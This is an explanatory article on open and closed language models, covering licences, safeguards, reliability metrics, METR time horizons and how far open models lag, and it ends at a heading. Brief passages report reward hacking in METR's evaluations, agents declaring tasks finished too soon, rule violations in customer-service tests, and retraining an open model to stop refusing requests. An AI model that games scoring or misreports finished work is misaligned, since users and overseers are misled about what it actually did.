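# What open and closed large language models do reliably, and how they fail

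## What are open and closed models, and what is reliability?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models.

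Developers release language models in two main ways. They publish an open-weight model, or open model, as files that anyone can download, run and modify. They keep a closed model's files private and let people use it only through a service that the developer controls. This difference determines who can examine, alter or withdraw a model. Users of either kind also need to know how often the model does a task correctly, which one impressive result cannot show.

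### Weights and training

The probabilities come from the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that the program multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern to turn the text so far into a prediction. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (TechNews, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which works out at about four and a half bits per weight. Developers often store weights at such low precision, a practice known as quantization, to make a model cheaper to run. K3 also uses only a fraction of its weights for each prediction. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, describes a network that activates 16 of 896 specialised parts for each token.

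In pretraining, the developer's software sets the model's weights by feeding it an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code, comparing each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The weights come to encode grammar, facts, writing styles and programming languages, but they contain no list of facts that an engineer could read and correct. This process favours likely text, which is not always true.

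A model that has only been pretrained doesn't consistently answer questions, and may respond to one with a list of further questions. Later training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person, another model or an automatic test scores them, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For K3, Moonshot generated tasks on a large scale in general reasoning, coding and work as an agent. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Politeness and refusals come largely from this later training, as do some bad habits, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

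All of this training shifts the probabilities of tokens, and the software that picks each token usually draws at random from the likelier ones. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that even closed services which let users adjust this randomness offer no fully deterministic setting. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer one day and a wrong one the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

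### From closed service to open source

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as one where the user enters text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes out. They define an open-weight release as one that includes the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a description of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the full set of probabilities for any input. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their data.

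Few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. When a headline calls a leading model "open source", usually only the weights are open. Full openness is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

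The more open a model is, the more of it a user can inspect. With a closed model, a user may see only the output. This makes it harder to estimate the model's confidence, which matters in uses such as medical diagnosis, because most estimation methods use the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is a poor substitute, because the percentage may not match those probabilities. Open weights let a user see the probabilities and all the intermediate calculations. If the training data is also open, a researcher can check whether it contained a test question.

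Users of a closed model can change their prompts and whatever settings the developer offers, while users of an open model can also retrain it. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot lets developers download, fine-tune and deploy Kimi K3. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller set of one's own examples. A researcher who also has the original data, the training code and enough computing power could repeat the original training with something left out and see what changes.

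The developer of a closed model can update or retire it at any time. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of two 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that researchers had compared in a published study. Neither version is available any more, so nobody can repeat the study. A downloaded copy of an open model stays the same for as long as someone stores it, but it can be hard to run. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, which is far beyond an ordinary laptop. People without such hardware rent the model from a hosting company, and then they depend on the host's choice of version and precision, much as users of a closed model depend on its developer.

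A licence can also restrict what users do with the weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT License, which allows commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Z.ai's own licence for GLM-5.3 allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but an institution with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service (IT之家, 2026, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*).

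### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers can build protection against misuse into the model itself or the system around it. Model-level safeguards are in the weights, where later training makes the model likely to refuse requests such as one for help with a nerve agent. Whoever hosts the model operates the system-level safeguards, which include filters on prompts and answers, hidden instructions placed before the user's message, monitoring, and account bans.

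Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, has elaborate safeguards. In most of Anthropic's own applications, the cybersecurity safeguards send queries they flag to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the biology safeguards send theirs to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. By default, the company keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Security teams and life scientists can apply to have their queries treated differently if the safeguards hinder their legitimate work.

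A closed product is different from the model inside it. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5, an earlier release, shared its base model with Mythos 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with conservative guardrails and reserved Mythos 5, which lacked those restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity, for a small group of partners. Mozilla notes that the published index scores it used for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol are for the deployed systems, including their fallback models. Comparing such a score with that of an open model run on its own therefore compares a whole system with a single model.

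A download of an open model includes only the weights. A company that hosts the model can add the same kinds of filter that a closed developer uses, but a person running it at home can leave them out and can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer's last chance to act is before it publishes the weights. Cornelißen reported that Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to IT之家, the company spent two extra weeks on safety assessment before the release.

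### The main models in December 2026

As GLM-5.3 shows, an announcement does not settle a model's release status. Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to cybersecurity companies (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). It released Carbon to the public on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), a month after Gemini 4 Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2 at once, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists the subscriptions that include them.

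"DeepSeek V4" refers to a family of models. DeepSeek (2026) open-sourced a preview in April. It released the official V4-Pro in August through its app, website and programming interface (API), according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). In September, it released V4.1-Flash with downloadable weights.

| Model | Developer | Kind | Release status | Source |
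|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | Available on paid Claude plans, the API and three outside cloud platforms | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | Available since 17 November in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API | Rojas |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | Generally available since 13 October | Kavukcuoglu |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | Generally available since 10 November | Kavukcuoglu |
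| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | Weights public since 28 August, own licence | Cornelißen |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open | Weights public since 27 July, own licence | Chang |
| DeepSeek V4 Preview | DeepSeek | Open | Open-sourced on 24 April | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Open | Weights public since September, MIT License | Franzen |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put two newer open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Most paid use has gone to closed models. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, between May and September 2025. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try open models.

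### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does a task across repeated attempts, rewordings and conditions. One success is enough to establish a capability, but reliability is a rate, so measuring it takes many attempts on the same unchanged model. A closed service may not guarantee that its model stays the same during testing.

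Suppose that a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Over *k* attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- the chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. The chance of five out of five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can generate five solutions and keep one that passes. A clinic that has the model summarise five patients' records needs all five summaries to be right. To get that 99% of the time, it would need a model that is right on 99.8% of single attempts.

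Attempts are seldom fully independent, because each one uses the same weights. If training left a gap, or the wording of the prompt is misleading, every attempt meets the same obstacle. An average score conceals this. Here are three imaginary models that each score 80% on a large set of tasks:

| How the 80% comes about | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds on 80% of attempts | 99.97% | 33% |
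| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed on 60% of attempts | 99.5% | 54% |
| Four-fifths of the tasks always succeed, one-fifth never do | 80% | 80% |

Retrying wastes money with the model in the bottom row, which fails the same fifth of tasks every time. It is still the easiest of the three to work with if its user can find out which tasks those are. Telling the three models apart requires running each task several times and recording the results for each task separately. Repeated runs measure only part of reliability, because small changes in a prompt can also change the outcome.

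Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that, despite impressive benchmark results, early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models declared finished too soon. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could still be better. These complaints show that the failures happen, but not how often.

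### Errors over many steps

The formula for repeated success also applies to a long task in which every step must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*^*n*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
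| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps will fail most hundred-step tasks if a single error ruins the task. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would let it handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The same calculation applies to the time horizon, a common measure of agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. For an 80% chance, the task can have at most 22 steps, and for a 99% chance, only one. If errors occurred at a constant rate, someone who needed an 80% success rate could hand over tasks only about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

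Agents can do better or worse on real tasks than this model predicts. They can do better because they can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing a hundred steps correctly from 37% to 90%. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 tests its own work as it goes, which is this kind of correction. But steps can also get harder as the work proceeds and the record of earlier steps grows, in which case a success rate measured on short tasks overestimates performance on long ones. An unnoticed early mistake also stays in the text from which the model predicts, so later steps build on it and repair becomes less likely. A single-step success rate is therefore a poor guide to performance on a long task, and evaluators have to measure that by running whole tasks of that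 length.

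## What can current models be relied on to do?

Language models are most dependable on tasks with exact success criteria that software can check. They are less dependable on everyday office and customer work, where instructions are looser and mistakes can go unnoticed. They do worst on work that only an experienced person can judge. In all three groups, models are less likely to succeed on longer tasks.

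### Tasks with checkable answers

Software can check answers in competition mathematics, formal proof and bounded programming. A competition problem usually has a known answer. Mathematicians write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, which let a computer verify every step. A bounded programming task comes with tests that the code must pass.

Reinforcement learning is easier when answers can be checked, because a program can score each attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this kind of training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Checkable answers also let users discard failed attempts automatically.

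OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks. This shows that the model can solve such a problem, but not how often it would succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured success rates since 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the most advanced models of late 2023 completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. AISI focuses on the most capable models, which have mostly been closed, and tests open ones where relevant.

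### How METR measures longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has turned this relationship between length and success into the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that software can score.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
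3. An agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where the agent meets the letter of the scoring without doing the task, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

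The result describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people in METR's tests are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

Among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, a closed model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

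*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon for a public model had reached 27 hours by November 2026. METR measured this on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and it is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. METR has also measured open models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but every model it added to its list between February and May 2026 was closed.

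### How much shorter is dependable work?

Few people would hand over a task that has a 50% chance of failing unless they could easily check the result. At 80% success, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong), less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. That assumption probably fails because tasks of the same length differ too much in difficulty.

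METR's curve allows for this. It gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *b* of about 0.8. Extending the curve gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
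| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | about 4 minutes | Extension of the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | Extension of the curve |

The last two rows are rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

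METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the ratio between them is still the same as for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about five hours at 80%. This extrapolates from a 2025 model, and METR's own measurement could differ considerably.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's earlier task set had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. The November set has more long tasks, but human times are still hard to determine. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in these times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic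 error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The speed of improvement is therefore better established than the length of task any one model can do.

### How standards and test setups change scores

Even for checkable tasks, someone has to decide what to check. Automatic tests can show that code works, but a software project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits the existing design and avoids unnecessary changes. For the benchmark FrontierCode, the coding company Cognition asked more than 20 open-source maintainers to define what makes a change "mergeable", or fit to accept into their project. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, this scoring has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark.

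According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version graded each attempt against a weighted list of criteria and averaged a model's score over five attempts. An attempt that failed any essential criterion scored zero, even if the code ran correctly. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, again testing whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, a closed model, scored 49.1%, the best in the company's comparison. By a maintainer's standard, code from even the leading models needs review.

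The software around a model can matter as much as the standard. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups for the same closed model. In the standard setup, Astra can carry forward only the notes it selects. In the other, an adapter built on OpenAI's features also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

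| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard setup and by about three with the adapter. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different developers, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI's service with the adapter's features switched on. Neither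 score is strong evidence of how the model handles messier work, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Open models have also played ARC-AGI-3, under different conditions. In its mid-year contest for open-source entries, ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to Tufa Labs, whose small open model plays by writing and running Python code. Better surrounding software has also helped on other tests. The maintainers of *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, replaced their software for running Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code. This change, along with corrections to the grading, raised the score on CORE-Bench so much that they declared the benchmark solved.

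### Documents, translation and office work

Summarising a report, translating a letter and answering questions about a supplied contract are easier for a model than answering from memory, because the facts it needs are in the prompt. The results are still harder to check than a proof. A summary can leave out an important exception, which the reader will notice only by going back to the original, and someone who needs a translation often can't judge its accuracy. Open and closed models are both useful for first drafts of this work, but fluency is weak evidence of accuracy, and how much of the output a person checks should depend on the stakes.

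Models generally perform worse in languages with little training text, because they have fewer examples of the grammar, idioms and specialised vocabulary to learn from, and less writing about the places where people speak those languages. Some knowledge can carry over from other languages, so a model may understand a question better than it can write the answer. Tokenizers also tend to split these languages into more pieces, which makes the same passage slower and more expensive to process. Open and closed models are both affected, although developers differ in which languages they collect. An English score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle Khmer or Yoruba. An organisation serving speakers of those languages needs to test the model on its own documents and have fluent readers mark the results.

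Office work on a computer involves many small actions as well as reading and writing. In OpenAI's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well models operate ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken roughly 75 minutes. Both models are closed. An agent at this level can save time on updating customer records or organising a calendar, as long as someone catches its wrong entries.

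In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, including closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude and open ones such as DeepSeek and Llama. They used a language model to sort the problems into categories, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of a test sample. Users complained most often about validity and reliability. The study can't show how often the chatbots fail, because people seldom post about satisfactory answers. Its data also end in June 2025.

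### Does a more accurate model give more consistent results?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton team tested 15 closed models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench.

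The team ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Property | What the metrics cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
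| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope with failures and new formats; rewording still causes trouble |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches success rates better; separation improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the result is | Fewer violations |

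The researchers measured consistency of outcome by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A task with four successes in five attempts scores 0.36. Because an agent that fails every task would be perfectly consistent, the score is not very informative without accuracy. The researchers kept the two measures separate to see whether they improve together.

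Accuracy rose substantially over two years of model releases, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Across repeated attempts, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but perform them in a different order. Their behavior varied even though deliberate randomness was turned off wherever the service allowed it.

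The safety results are more encouraging, though the most common violation on τ-bench, charging or refunding the wrong amount, would matter to an airline. The team used a language model to identify violations, and it can make mistakes. They also tested only one agent setup for each benchmark, and others might produce steadier behaviour. Errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because the answer key sometimes marked correct work as wrong.

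*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the choice of judge. An agent that leads on average may therefore still be the worse choice for a particular job. A company choosing a customer-service agent would learn more from running fifty of its own cases several times each than from a small difference on a leaderboard.

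Inconsistency is more tolerable when someone checks the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Work that is hard to score

Choosing a research question, deciding which evidence matters and designing a fair test are tasks with no answer key. METR's November update included some work of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results may soon be out of date.

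A model that is excellent at checkable work can still misjudge what a task requires. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Mistakes like these can make the result useless even if every later step is done competently.

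Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on the institute's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time. The models that METR and Hong name in these findings, Mythos 5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are all closed, so the results provide little evidence about open models.

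Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that benchmark horizons overstate how much real work a model can take over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from scores on Epoch's capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. But METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. An 80% horizon of several hours on METR's tasks could therefore correspond to minutes on a company's own research.

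## How far do open models trail closed ones?

Researchers have measured reliability mainly on closed models. Open models can do the same work after a lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind on a broad index. Estimates from private tests and from cybersecurity range from four to ten months.

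### Calculating a lag

The basic method is to count the days between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that scored as high. Raschka does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

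| Open model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag shows no steady trend across these five releases. Ergo has the longest lag even though it is the newest. It is the best American open model, and the leading Chinese open model is about three months ahead of it.

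A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models first reached the performance that open models have now matched. It doesn't predict when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index with 368. It also counts only public releases, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. If Epoch AI required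 the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months, averaged over nearly three years from January 2023. The newer estimate covers five months. The average gap rose from about 7 index points to 8, and the newer figure has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the two estimates are weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

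The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models lagged by 4.4 months. It estimated that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so at any given date a closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as an open one could. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

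These estimates concern the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

### Public and private tests

Open models look closer to closed ones on public benchmarks, which anyone can download, than on private ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. For most benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 130 days later. The lag was shortest around then and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

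One possible explanation is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Public benchmark questions and answers are on the web, so a developer that doesn't filter them out carefully will train on them. Another is tuning, where a developer trains a model on similar tasks and keeps whichever version scores best, which raises the score more than general ability. Closed developers can do both too, so this would shorten the measured lag only if open developers did more of it. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open developers tune more heavily to public benchmarks, and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

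The difference between public and private results doesn't prove this, because the two groups of tests cover different subjects. All three reasoning benchmarks in the 17-benchmark analysis were private, so open models may just be weaker at reasoning. Some private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI has had access to material from one of them, FrontierMath. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret also often run open models through outside hosts, which can slightly lower those models' scores.

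The choice of tests also affects the measured trend. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 measures from the same company had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come in coding. That date has now passed, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind on a related index.

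Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that using one fixed set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once the leading closed models score close to full marks on a benchmark, they have little room to improve, so open models can catch up on it while remaining well behind on harder ones.

### CAISI's scale

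The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reduces this problem by estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. On CAISI's scale, a model of ability *a* succeeds on a task of difficulty *d* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

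A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance, or odds of one to one. Adding 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Ten to one is a 91% chance. The effect on the percentage depends on where the model starts:

| Chance of success | Chance for a model 400 points higher |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same improvement in ability adds 43 percentage points to a score of 10% and only nine to a score of 90%. A small difference between two high scores can therefore reflect a large difference in ability.

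CAISI's July table compares GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model, with Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. The last column compares the odds implied by each pair of scores and expresses the result in points.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Approximate gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answering graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 40 |
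| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in open-source software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 180 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solving hacking challenges | 39.3% | 65.6% | 190 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% | 280 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 300 |

The conversion is rough because three of these benchmarks give credit for partly finished work, but the contrast between the top and bottom rows is still clear. The two models score about the same on GPQA Diamond, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scores nearly twice as high on PortBench.

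PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, so contamination and tuning could explain part of the contrast. They can't easily explain all of it, because ExploitBench is public and has almost as large a gap. GPQA uses short multiple-choice questions, and both models score close to full marks, while PortBench and ExploitBench require long agentic work. GLM-5.2 was nearly level on hard questions but well behind on long projects, where a small error rate per step does the most damage.

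Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI rated its overall ability closest to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. CAISI estimated overall ability using a statistical model fitted to 35 language models and 15 benchmarks. The estimate reduces each language model's ability to one number, which can only be an approximation because the gaps in the table vary so much.

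### Cyber ability

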